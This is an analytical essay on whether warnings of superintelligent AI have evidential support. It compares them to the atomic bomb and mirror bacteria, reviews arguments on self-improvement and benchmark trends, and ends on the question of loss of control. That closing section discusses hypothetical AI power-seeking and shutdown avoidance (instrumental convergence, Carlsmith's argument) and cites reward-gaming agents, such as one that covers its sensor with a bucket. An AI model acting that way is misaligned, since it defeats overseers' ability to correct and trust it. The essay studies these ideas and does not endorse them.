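In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford said that anyone who expected useful power from splitting atoms was talking "moonshine". Yudkowsky treats this as an expert mistaking the difficulty of using his own tools for a lasting barrier, but describes it as a remark about fission, which nobody discovered until 1938. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary*, Rutherford was discussing bombardment with protons, which takes far more energy than it releases. Backreaction's *Advent calendar 23* (2011) calls the remark perfectly reasonable in context, and compares the method to making antimatter at CERN to fuel an engine.

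Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Nazi Germany, read a report of the speech and thought of a way round the problem. As BBC's *A Point of View* explains it, a neutron that hits a nucleus might release two neutrons, each of which hits another nucleus and releases two more. After 80 rounds there would be 2^80, or about 10^24, neutrons, which is roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. But Szilard knew of no element that behaved like this. His 1934 patent application relied partly on particles that nobody had observed, and one of the reactions he proposed, with beryllium, uses up more energy than it releases. A sceptic could fairly have said that the decisive step had no support. The discovery of fission soon changed this:

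| Date | What physicists had | Which demand it met |
|---|---|---|
| September 1933 | Szilard's idea, but no suitable element | Neither |
| March 1939 | Measurements in Paris and New York showing that fission releases more neutrons than it uses | Weak, for a chain reaction |
| March 1940 | A calculation of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need | Weak, for a bomb |
| December 1942 | A working reactor in Chicago | Strong, for a chain reaction |
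| Early 1945 | A settled design for a plutonium bomb | Strong, for a bomb |

The first test followed in July 1945. A government that accepted a supported route would have had more than five years' notice of the bomb, compared with only a few months if it had insisted on a blueprint. But it would have had to act on flawed figures. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, who made the 1940 calculation in Britain, thought that about 600 grams of uranium-235 would be enough, when a simple sphere of it needs about 50 kilograms. They were still right that the amount was manageable and that the main obstacle was separating uranium-235 from ordinary uranium.

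During the war, physicists also considered whether a bomb might set fire to the atmosphere. As Idle Words explains, two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can form magnesium and an alpha particle, releasing 17.7 million electronvolts. The fear was based on a real reaction that releases heat, but physicists still had to find out whether the burning air would gain energy faster than it lost it.

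Three Manhattan Project scientists concluded in a 1946 report, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, that energy losses to radiation always exceed the gains. Although they deliberately exaggerated the danger wherever the physics was uncertain, the losses were still about 1.6 times the gains at the worst point they considered. They still wanted further work because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support. According to later calculations, igniting the oceans would take a 20-million-megaton bomb and water with twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as it really has.

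This fear failed at an identifiable step, so we can use the weak demand to dismiss a danger as well as to support one. Idle Words attributes the physicists' confidence to their understanding of the laws of nuclear reactions. Nobody has comparable laws for intelligence, so nobody can show by a similar calculation that people will build a superintelligent system or that they cannot.

### Assemblers and mirror bacteria

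In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler described molecular assemblers, machines that would build almost anything by moving reactive molecules into exact positions. He warned that self-copying assemblers might spread out of control. He cited the ribosome, which builds proteins inside living cells, as a natural example of a molecular machine. In 1992 he published detailed calculations for artificial ones.

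The Nobel-winning chemist Richard Smalley objected in 2001 that an assembler's fingers would be too fat to fit around the reaction and too sticky to let go of the atoms. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and that enzymes work without them. When a chemistry magazine published their debate in December 2003, Smalley answered that enzymes need water, which would rule out many of the materials Drexler hoped to make. Drexler said his machines would work by mechanical control and not need water, but neither man could point to an experiment that settled the matter.

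According to Soft Machines' *Against nanoethics*, Nordmann wanted scientists to distinguish publicly between "what is physically possible and what is technically feasible", and he repeated a call for an academy to investigate whether molecular manufacturing was a real possibility. The American National Research Council examined the question in 2006 and found that people could calculate what molecular manufacturing systems might do in theory but could not reliably predict what they would achieve. It recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations. Nobody has since built a general-purpose assembler, which is not very surprising, since in 2003 there were few working components to connect the ribosome with Drexler's designs.

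A more recent warning, about mirror bacteria, had better support. Living things build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars, and a mirror bacterium would reverse both. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that mirror bacteria might evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants. They also published a technical report of about 300 pages. Nobody had made a mirror bacterium, and the scientists thought making one would take at least a decade.

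Ordinary bacteria were the natural example for mirror bacteria, since mirror-image molecules react with one another just as the originals do. Chemists had already made mirror versions of several enzymes, including one of 883 amino acids that copies DNA into RNA. Researchers had also identified the main obstacles, including making a mirror ribosome and assembling a living cell from non-living parts. The evidence of harm was less direct, because it came largely from experiments with mirror molecules, which immune cells have trouble breaking down. The scientists recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria unless new evidence showed it would be safe. One of them, the biologist Kate Adamala, had been working towards a mirror cell and stopped.

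The atomic bomb in 1940 and mirror bacteria in 2024 were credible dangers before anyone had built either. Most of the steps relied on something people had already measured or made, and critics knew which steps to dispute. For example, a chemist who doubts that anyone can make a mirror ribosome can challenge that step without arguing about the end of the world. The warning about mirror bacteria was also more credible because some of the people who gave it were giving up their own research. As with polywater, severity did not make a warning credible. The worst outcome feared from the bomb was that it would ignite the atmosphere, and calculations ruled that out.

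### How much evidence is enough?

How complete a route has to be depends partly on how much harm would come from misjudging it. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists cannot avoid this issue, because evidence never proves a hypothesis, so somebody has to decide when the evidence is strong enough. People should want much better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also asked how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had needed to be, before they set off the first bomb, that it would not cause a runaway reaction. Philosophers call the risk of harm from such errors inductive risk.

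Suppose that an unnecessary precaution costs *F*, and that a disaster which the precaution would have prevented costs *M*. If *p* is the probability that the danger is real, taking the precaution is better on average when

*pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*, or *p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*).

If failing to prevent a disaster would be 99 times as bad as taking a needless precaution, people should act on any probability above 1 per cent. If it would be only twice as bad, they should act only above 33 per cent. In 1939 Fermi told his colleague Isidor Rabi that a chain reaction in uranium was a remote possibility, by which he meant 10 per cent. Without disputing the estimate, Rabi answered that 10 per cent is not remote if people may die of it.

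A company that calls its AI system safe is also making a hypothesis, and the worse the possible disaster, the more evidence it should have to provide. Stopping AI research could also do serious harm, for instance by delaying medicines or giving governments powers they later abuse, so people who want to stop it need good evidence too.

The philosopher Heather Douglas argued in 2000 that inductive risk also affects choices scientists make before they reach a conclusion. In one of her examples, pathologists disagreed about which slides of rat livers from a study of the pollutant dioxin showed tumours. Counting every doubtful slide as showing a tumour makes regulators less likely to overlook a poison but more likely to restrict a harmless chemical. Researchers who test AI systems face a similar choice when they decide whether to count a half-finished task as a success.

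Douglas also holds that values may affect how much evidence people require but may not replace it. The horror of extinction can justify acting when the route to a feared system is less fully worked out, but it is not a reason to believe that such a route exists.

### Extraordinary claims and irrefutable ones

Critics often quote a slogan that Carl Sagan made famous, that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Probability theory gives this a clear meaning, because new evidence multiplies the odds on a claim by how many times likelier that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A claim with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has odds of 1 to 999. Evidence that is 100 times likelier if the claim is true raises the odds to 100 to 999, or a probability of about 9 per cent, so the claim is still probably false. Two independent findings that are each ten times likelier if the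 claim is true would have the same effect, so several ordinary results can together amount to extraordinary evidence.

People also have to decide which claims are extraordinary. Machines have overtaken humans at many tasks, so the claim that they will overtake humans at another is fairly ordinary. Idle Words makes fun of a much stronger claim, that a machine could improve itself quickly and without limit. In its story, a robot redesigns itself over a weekend until its jokes are so funny that humanity dies laughing. The speed of the improvement and its lack of a limit are separate claims, and each needs its own evidence. So does the claim that human intelligence is close to the most any machine could reach.

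The talk also recommends taking an outside view. If strangers in robes argue persuasively that a UFO will arrive in two years, a listener who cannot find a mistake in their argument should still doubt it, because everything else about them suggests a cult. This is a good reason to distrust arguments that are merely persuasive and to ask for measurements that other people can repeat. It is a much weaker objection to claims that such measurements already support.

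Floridi also complains that belief in a coming superintelligence is "irrefutable" in the way that faith is. He is right in the sense that no failure can refute a claim with no date attached, but the same is true of any claim that something is achievable, such as the claim that chemists could make a mirror bacterium.

Forecasts about particular steps can still be proved wrong. Floridi predicted that no program would win the gold medal of the Loebner Prize, a contest modelled on the Turing test, before 16 July 2018, and none did. Yudkowsky once asked a panel of famous researchers, most of whom agreed that AGI was far off, to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two answered. One example was a score of 80 or 90 per cent on Winograd schemas, sentences in which it takes common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. The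 best recent result at the time was between 50 and 60 per cent. Programs reached about 70 per cent within months and about 90 per cent in 2019, around the time the two years ran out or shortly afterwards.

Yudkowsky's own position is harder to test. If every sign of AGI can be disputed until AGI exists, his supporters can keep expecting it whatever happens. He accepts, though, that another collapse in enthusiasm and funding for AI would suggest that AGI is further away. People who share his fears could also reverse his challenge by naming the least impressive thing that would make them worry less if AI still could not do it in two years.

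Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, give some idea of where such tests would help. They used language models to analyse arguments about AI on Lex Fridman's podcast, including 209 conclusions about existential risk. The guests are hardly a representative sample, but those on opposite sides disagreed mainly about forecasts and about causes and effects, and rarely about current facts. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks people overstate the danger, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks a superintelligent system can't be controlled in the long run. Both regard extinction as unacceptable, and they agree about the present state of the technology. They differ over how fast new capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from failures, so a new measurement of what AI can do should change their minds only if it bears on one of those questions.

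## Is there now a workable route to superintelligent AI?

Floridi wrote in 2015 that nobody had any idea how to begin engineering true AI. His readers then had little to go on except arguments from principle. Researchers have since measured a great deal of progress, but those arguments still matter because some are meant to show that no such progress can lead to superintelligence, and others that people will almost certainly build it eventually.

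### From brains to human-level machines

Chalmers divides the case for superintelligence into three steps: people will build AI at least as intelligent as an average human, this will lead to AI more intelligent than any human, and that AI will lead to superintelligence. He defines superintelligence as a system as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He allows centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others. He also assumes at every step that nothing gets in the way, such as a nuclear war or a ban on the research.

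One of his arguments for the first step is about copying the brain:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will be able to emulate it, which means simulating its inner workings closely enough to reproduce roughly the same behaviour.
3. If people emulate it, there will be AI.
4. Therefore, unless something stops them, there will be AI.

Chalmers calls the brain a machine because, like every other organ, it seems to consist of parts that interact according to laws. The physicist Roger Penrose thinks the brain uses quantum processes that no algorithm can match. But Chalmers's argument doesn't require an ordinary computer, and if those processes are physical, engineers might build a device that uses them. The philosopher John Searle objects that an emulation might behave like a person without understanding anything. Chalmers sets this objection aside because his argument concerns only what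 a system can do. He cannot rule out that the mind is partly non-physical and affects the brain in ways no machine could copy, though he sees little evidence for this.

The argument provides little evidence about what anyone can do now. Nobody has emulated a human brain, and the second premise relies mostly on the general progress of science. The argument does give a reason to think that human-level AI is achievable, but by a method that the leading AI companies are not using.

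His other argument starts from evolution, which produced human intelligence without any foresight. People have foresight, so they should be able to produce intelligence much faster. The argument's weak point is that evolution may have succeeded by luck. Even if intelligence evolved on only one planet in a billion, everyone who wondered how hard it was to produce would live on one of those planets and see the same success we see. Evolution may also have needed a history too complicated for anyone to repeat. Chalmers mentions both objections, but thinks the argument still creates a presumption in favour of AI.

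### From human level to superintelligence

Moving beyond human-level AI is easiest if people have built it by what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because getting better at reproducing does not give parents cleverer children. Brain emulation isn't clearly extendible either, since a more accurate copy of an ordinary brain would be no more intelligent than the original, although engineers could run it faster or make many copies. Chalmers thinks emulation would still lead to more intelligent AI, because emulated brains would probably help people find an extendible method soon afterwards. Machine learning, in which a program adjusts itself to fit data or to succeed at a task, looks much more promising because its users can improve the learning algorithm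 or train for longer. Today's leading systems come from machine learning, which supports this part of the argument.

The last step depends on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose each generation of AI is 10 per cent more intelligent than the one before. After 49 generations, the total increase is

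1.1^49 ≈ 107,

or more than a hundredfold. But suppose returns diminish, so that a 10 per cent gain leads to a 5 per cent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. The total is then

1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × 1.0125 × … ≈ 1.21,

and no number of generations will produce a system more than about 21 per cent better than the starting point. Good's argument does not say which of these is closer to the truth.

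Chalmers also admits that the result depends on how people measure intelligence. A quantity that grows exponentially on one scale grows in a straight line on a logarithmic scale. He restates the argument without referring to intelligence. This version requires only a capacity that helps systems create successors with more of it, and that also improves something people care about as it grows. His example is programming ability, which might improve reasoning as it grows. This version is easier to test, because people can measure how well a system programs. They would still have to show that better programming leads to, for instance, better science or strategy, and Chalmers calls such correlations a substantive question.

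### Is there a proof that learning cannot work?

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to prove that machine learning could never produce human-level intelligence. If they are right, the most promising extendible method would fail at the first step. They accept that thinking may be a form of computation, but deny that anyone can find the right computation by training a program on human behaviour.

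Their proof is about an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia. She collects examples that pair a situation, *s*, with something a person might do in it. Her data are perfect, and she may use any learning method, including methods that nobody has invented yet. The program she is looking for, *A*, has to fit in a limited amount of memory, and it only has to do slightly better than guessing:

Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + *ε*(*n*).

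*B* is the set of all possible behaviours, *B*ₛ contains the ones a human might show in situation *s*, and *n* is the length of the situation's description. The margin *ε*(*n*) may shrink as situations get more complex, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*. If 2 of 8 possible behaviours are ones a human might show, guessing succeeds a quarter of the time, and the program has to beat that rate by *ε*(*n*).

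van Rooij and colleagues then connect Dr Ingenia's task to a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone receives a stream of data and a promise that one of two things is true. Either a short program predicts the data perfectly, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The puzzle is to say which. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had already shown in 2022 that this is intractable, meaning that the work grows so fast with the size of the puzzle that no computer could keep up. But if Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method, she could solve the puzzle quickly. She would run her method on the data, test the resulting program on fresh examples, and answer "perfect" if it beat chance. So she cannot have a fast method.

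The paper concludes that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that resembles a human mind only in tests that are not rigorous enough.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in the proof. Dr Ingenia's examples are supposed to come from human behaviour, but the proof requires her method to work on data from any source that a computer can sample efficiently. Such sources include cryptographic functions designed to hide any pattern. The proof therefore shows that no fast method can learn everything, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s. Human behaviour is far from arbitrary, since human chess moves, for example, follow the rules of chess.

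Guerzhoy notes that the mathematics of the proof stays the same if "human behaviour" is replaced with "the labels on the photographs in ImageNet", a well-known image collection, yet programs learned to classify those photographs more than ten years ago. The same proof would show that nobody can train a program to tell dark pictures from light ones. To repair it, someone would have to define human behaviour mathematically and show that it is hard to learn, even for systems whose design already favours the right kinds of pattern. One possible repair uses the fact that people can carry out complicated algorithms with pen and paper, including some whose results look random. But a program may be able to learn those algorithms if the data include the intermediate steps.

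This reply is convincing about the flaw, but Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that human behaviour is learnable. Even a repaired proof might not rule out superintelligence, because the proof is about imitating people, while those who fear superintelligent AI fear a system that outperforms people. In Dr Ingenia's formula, a chess program that always found better moves than any human would count as a failure, because its moves would lie outside *B*ₛ.

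Guerzhoy (2026) later surveyed such arguments in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* and found that many come down to the claim that language models cannot learn some ability from a feasible amount of data. He adds that physical processes did produce human-level language on Earth, so anyone who believes they cannot feasibly do so must either accept that something fantastically improbable happened here or doubt a widely held assumption in computer science, that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. A less drastic answer is that the particular problem evolution solved was never intractable.

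Landgrebe and Smith (2026) go further in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, dated 9 October, arguing that AGI is mathematically impossible because human beings are complex systems whose behaviour no computer model can capture. If they are right, exact brain emulation is hopeless, but other routes may not be, because intelligence doesn't seem to require exact models. People cope with open-ended and unpredictable surroundings without being able to model them accurately, and a doctor can treat a patient without predicting what every cell will do.

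### Would self-improvement run away?

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence. He doubts that self-improving systems will then quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person.

Even fast growth is often too slow for that. Intelligence would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold if it grew by 2 per cent a year, and 20 years if it doubled every two years. Most defenders have faster growth in mind. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad compares this to a famous 1960 calculation that the world's population was growing fast enough to become infinite by 2026. Population growth later slowed, and the population is now about eight billion.

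One reason to expect AI progress to slow is that good ideas get harder to find, as they have in other fields. In the 1950s, each billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty new drugs being approved in the United States. By the 2000s, it led to fewer than one. Computer chips improved steadily from 1971 to 2014 only because companies kept spending more and hiring more researchers, while the progress per unit of research fell by a factor of 18. Replacing human researchers with machines would not change this, because the easy discoveries would already have been made.

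Bottlenecks can also slow a whole process down. If engineers make nine-tenths of it instantaneous but cannot speed up the rest, it runs only ten times faster. Improving AI hardware involves mining, building factories and generating electricity, and nobody can make all of these thousands of times faster overnight. Transistors also have little room left to shrink, because they are already only about ten times as wide as an atom.

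Thorstad's most original objection is that performance grows much more slowly than the resources used to improve it. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling, exponential growth in computing power has produced at best linear gains. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

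He also thinks that Chalmers gave very little evidence for the proportionality thesis. Chalmers pointed out that Alan Turing was only somewhat better at design than an average person, yet Turing designed a computer and an average person designs nothing important. This is one data point from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful. Chalmers also confuses intelligence with design ability, because some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing and could not have designed a computer.

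These are good reasons to distrust a confident prediction of an explosion, but they do not show that one is impossible, because AI might increase the amount of research faster than the problems get harder. Suppose each doubling of AI's ability takes three times as much work as the last. If the improved system does twice as much research per month, the next doubling takes 1.5 times as long, and progress slows. If it does four times as much, perhaps because it is also cheaper to run and companies use more copies, the next doubling takes three-quarters as long, and progress accelerates. Thorstad acknowledges that several models of explosive growth already include diminishing returns.

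Superintelligent AI could also be dangerous without an intelligence explosion. Thirty years of steady human effort could produce a system that outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, even if the system never improved itself. Thorstad's arguments make a sudden jump less likely, but they don't rule out this slower route, which would give people more time to prepare.

### What do the measurements record?

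Thorstad challenged defenders of the singularity hypothesis to name a plausible measure of performance that grows exponentially. The best-known candidate is the 50 per cent time horizon used by METR, an American non-profit that tests AI systems. METR gives a system tasks, mostly in software, and measures the length of each task by how long skilled people take to do it. The system's time horizon is the length of task that it completes in half of its attempts.

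| System | Date | 50 per cent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Released March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-5 | Released August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Released February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Tested March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

*Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) estimated that the length of tasks AI systems can complete had doubled every 89 days since 2024, and about every 196 days over the whole series since 2019. METR corrected its method in March, lowering recent values by up to 20 per cent. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) gives a doubling time of a little over four months for a stricter version of the measure, in which systems have to succeed 80 per cent of the time.

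In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so an estimate of "at least 16 hours" does not show whether progress sped up or slowed down beyond that point. A 50 per cent success rate is also far too low for many uses, and a self-contained programming task with a clear right answer is easier to delegate to AI than most jobs.

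Extrapolations depend heavily on the doubling time. A month of full-time work is about 160 hours, ten times the last measurement, and a tenfold increase takes about 3.3 doublings. If the length doubles every 89 days, systems would reach 160 hours about ten months after March 2026. With a doubling time of four months, they would take a little over 13 months, and with seven months, almost two years. These estimates are of little use unless the trend continues well beyond the range measured so far.

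The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems) into one Capabilities Index. The best score was 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025. It reached 167 in September 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Epoch's *GPT-6 Astra*. Epoch found that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90 per cent faster than before. The rate has hardly changed since then, averaging about 16 points a year from GPT-5 to Astra.

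METR's measure grows exponentially while Epoch's grows in a nearly straight line, although both describe many of the same systems. This is the problem of scale that Chalmers noticed. A point on Epoch's index has no natural meaning, so neither its straight line nor METR's curve proves or refutes an explosion. The lack of a clear acceleration in either measure in 2026 is more informative, because people would expect to see one if AI were already improving itself faster and faster.

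ARC-AGI-3 tests whether systems can work out the rules of unfamiliar games by playing them. People can solve every game. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the highest score by a leading system was 0.5 per cent. Claude Opus 5 scored about 30 per cent in July. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation published two scores for Astra from the same day in September. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard software that connects any system to the games, and 99.9 per cent with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the system keeps in memory.

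The foundation treats the lower score as the fair comparison between companies. The higher score is relevant to what people can get out of the system with the right equipment around it. By either score, the rise since March is very large and hard to reconcile with the idea that these systems only repeat what they have seen. The foundation does not claim that Astra is AGI, and a game with a few hidden rules is much simpler than a laboratory or a government.

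Landgrebe and Smith dismiss rising benchmark scores because of contamination, flawed construction and strategic optimisation. Their concerns have some basis. In February 2026 OpenAI released an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming test, showing that leading systems had seen some of the problems in training. Among 138 problems that systems often failed, at least 59.4 per cent had faulty checks that rejected correct answers. Epoch corrected errors affecting 42 per cent of the problems in FrontierMath, its test of advanced mathematics. But while contamination raises scores, checks that reject correct answers lower them. Scores have also risen on newer tests like ARC-AGI-3, which leave less room for contamination.

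### How much AI research does AI do?

An intelligence explosion requires AI to improve AI. El Louadi wrote in *Humanity in the Age of AI* (November 2025) that there had been "exactly zero instances" of this in the sense Good described. According to him, self-improvement experiments had produced modest gains over one or two cycles before levelling off, and human researchers had conceived every major new design. He also calculated that yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while spending on research and development rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion.

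The MMLU figures are weak evidence of diminishing returns. Scores can't exceed 100 per cent, so gains have to shrink once systems get most answers right. Epoch's broader index also accelerated over part of the same period. El Louadi's claim about self-improvement was more important, and the companies have since published figures that complicate it.

Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its Claude models wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its products and research in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In September the company estimated that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks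 that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still choose the priorities.

The companies produced these figures about their own products, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind the 26 per cent. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that more than half of OpenAI's successful tasks of four to eight hours still needed human intervention. The amount of code a system writes is also a poor measure of its contribution to research, because it can write most of the code for an experiment that somebody else thought of.

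Outsiders have found a similar gap between doing the work and knowing what is worth doing. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents two research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to establish a general rule, but both failures occurred at the stage that matters most for self-improvement. In MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026), the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang report that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, which suggests that something other than writing code was limiting releases, much as Thorstad would expect.

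Anthropic has found no sustained doubling in the pace of its research, which is compatible with its other figures. If AI did a quarter of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, the research would take three-quarters as long, so its pace would rise by only a third. To double the pace in this way, AI would have to do half the work. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat, even though benchmark scores kept rising.

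More than 20 researchers take the possibility of an explosion more seriously in a paper covered by Exame in *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years* (September 2026). According to Exame, the paper says some tentative extrapolations suggest that AI could automate research projects lasting months by mid-2028. Three months of full-time work is about 480 hours, or 30 times the time horizon METR last measured. To reach that by mid-2028, time horizons would have to double every five or six months, which is slower than their recent pace. But time horizons describe tasks that someone has already defined, and a researcher on a project of several months spends much of the time deciding what to try next.

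El Louadi's claim therefore still holds in its strict form, since nobody has shown a system that improves its successors generation after generation without people. In 2025 critics could also point out that people did nearly all the work of improving AI, but by the companies' own accounts this is no longer true.

### Could the present approach run out?

Yann LeCun has long argued that language models don't have something that more training won't supply. In Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026), he calls them "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. Guerzhoy reads an earlier paper of LeCun's as arguing that intelligence requires a world model (an internal representation of how the world works), which language models lack. A large enough network could represent such a model in principle, so Guerzhoy thinks the real question is whether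 a system can learn one from text.

The results on ARC-AGI-3 count somewhat against LeCun, because a system has to form some idea of how each game works to win. They don't settle the matter, since the games are much smaller than the physical world. His objection also applies less directly to systems that learn from images or by trial and error than to systems trained only on text. If he is right, the present trend will level off at some point, and further progress will require a new idea.

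In 2025 many researchers shared his doubts. In a survey for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), published that March, 76 per cent of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. They answered before any of the results from 2026, so the survey does not show how they would interpret the newer evidence.

Money and electricity may run short before ideas do. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, those four companies planned to invest 77 per cent more than the year before. If their spending kept growing at that rate for five more years, it would reach

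$725 billion × 1.77^5 ≈ $12.6 trillion a year,

which is roughly a tenth of everything the world now produces. It will obviously slow down before then. In September 2026 Epoch estimated that the largest AI data centre in operation could draw about 946 megawatts, close to the output of a large nuclear reactor, and nobody can build many of those in a year. Better algorithms could make up for some of the shortfall. But much of the progress so far has depended on rapidly growing inputs, so anyone who extends the trend to 2030 or beyond needs to explain where the inputs will come from.

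### Which steps have support?

The following steps might lead from today's systems to superintelligent AI. Not all of them are necessary, since people could keep doing the research themselves for longer.

| Step | Evidence by October 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning produces broad abilities that people can keep improving | Several independent measures, with known faults | Supported |
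| AI does much of the engineering in AI research | Companies' own figures and a few outside studies | Partly supported |
| AI completes projects that take people months | Trends in shorter tasks | Extrapolated |
| AI chooses research questions and judges the results reliably | Little, and some evidence against | Missing |
| Each generation improves the next enough to keep progress going without people | No demonstration | Missing |
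| A system outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks | Human-level or better results on some tasks | Extrapolated |

A route to superintelligent AI is now more than a possibility, because it has working components and measured trends connect some of them to the next step. A critic can also say where the route might fail, for example by predicting that in two years AI agents will still be unable to choose good research questions.

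Researchers now know much less about how to build superintelligent AI than physicists knew about how to build an atomic bomb in 1940. Frisch and Peierls knew what physical process would make a bomb explode, so they could calculate how much uranium it would need, although they got the figure wrong. Nobody can say how much computing power, data or time a superintelligent system would need, or whether any amount would be enough with present methods. The evidence is closer to a measured trend than to a specified route. The route to mirror bacteria was also clearer, because chemists could list the main parts still missing, whereas AI researchers disagree about whether anything is missing.

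Floridi's claim that nobody knows how to begin is no longer true if it is about performance, because people now know how to make systems that do more intellectual tasks each year. It may still be true of a machine that really thinks, which is what he was writing about, since the tests measure only what systems do. Nobody knows how to get from current systems to superintelligence, but companies are betting hundreds of billions of dollars that the method they have been using will keep working for long enough to get there.

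## Is there evidence that such a system would escape control?

A superintelligent AI would escape control only if it acted against the intentions of the people responsible for it and resisted or evaded their attempts to correct it. The fear of losing control therefore requires evidence that a system would behave this way, as well as evidence that one could be built. A system that did what people meant and stopped when told to could still help a tyrant do great harm, but it would remain under human control.

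### Why different goals might lead to the same means

The usual reason for expecting a system to resist human control is instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals give a system reasons to seek the same means. A system that proves theorems and a system that sells shoes can both achieve more with extra money and computing power. Neither can achieve anything once someone has switched it off, so both have a reason to avoid shutdown even if nobody built in malice or a fear of death. Bostrom argued in 2012 that many intelligent agents will probably pursue things that would raise their chance of success across a wide range of goals and situations.

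The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses this idea in a well-known argument for existential risk. In his terms, an AI system is misaligned if it behaves in unintended ways because of a problem with its objectives. He argues that by 2070:

1. People will be able to build, at an affordable cost, powerful AI systems that plan and act on their own.
2. They will have strong incentives to do so.
3. Building aligned systems will be much harder than building misaligned ones that still look attractive to use.
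4. Some misaligned systems will seek power over people in high-impact ways.
5. This will grow until humanity as a whole has lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Instrumental convergence supports steps 3 and 4. If power helps achieve almost any goal, it is hard to find a useful goal that gives a system no reason to seek power.

### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, replies that the usefulness of power does not show that agents will pursue it. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Agents have several goals, and they don't sacrifice the rest to whichever one would benefit most from extra power.

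The argument also depends on how much power an agent would pursue. Most people seek a little power, for example by working for a salary, but hardly anyone tries to rule the world. Carlsmith's conclusion requires what Thorstad calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would pursue goals such as power to the point that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

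One defence of this claim is that people will build misaligned systems without noticing. Thorstad accepts that some misalignment is likely. One simple agent, rewarded for keeping down the number of dry tomatoes it could see, learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering. Another, which had learned to open chests with keys, kept collecting keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. But a system that cared slightly too much about green tea would also be misaligned. Misalignment supports the fear only if the system sees very little wrong with disempowering humanity, or values something else enough to outweigh that wrong.

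Thorstad doubts that advanced systems will go so badly wrong. Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligent system that is asked to cure cancer quickly and gives everyone tumours to test drugs on them. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would do this, it said no and gave sensible moral reasons. He argues that models trained on vast amounts of human writing understand instructions far better than the simple agents in the bucket and key examples.

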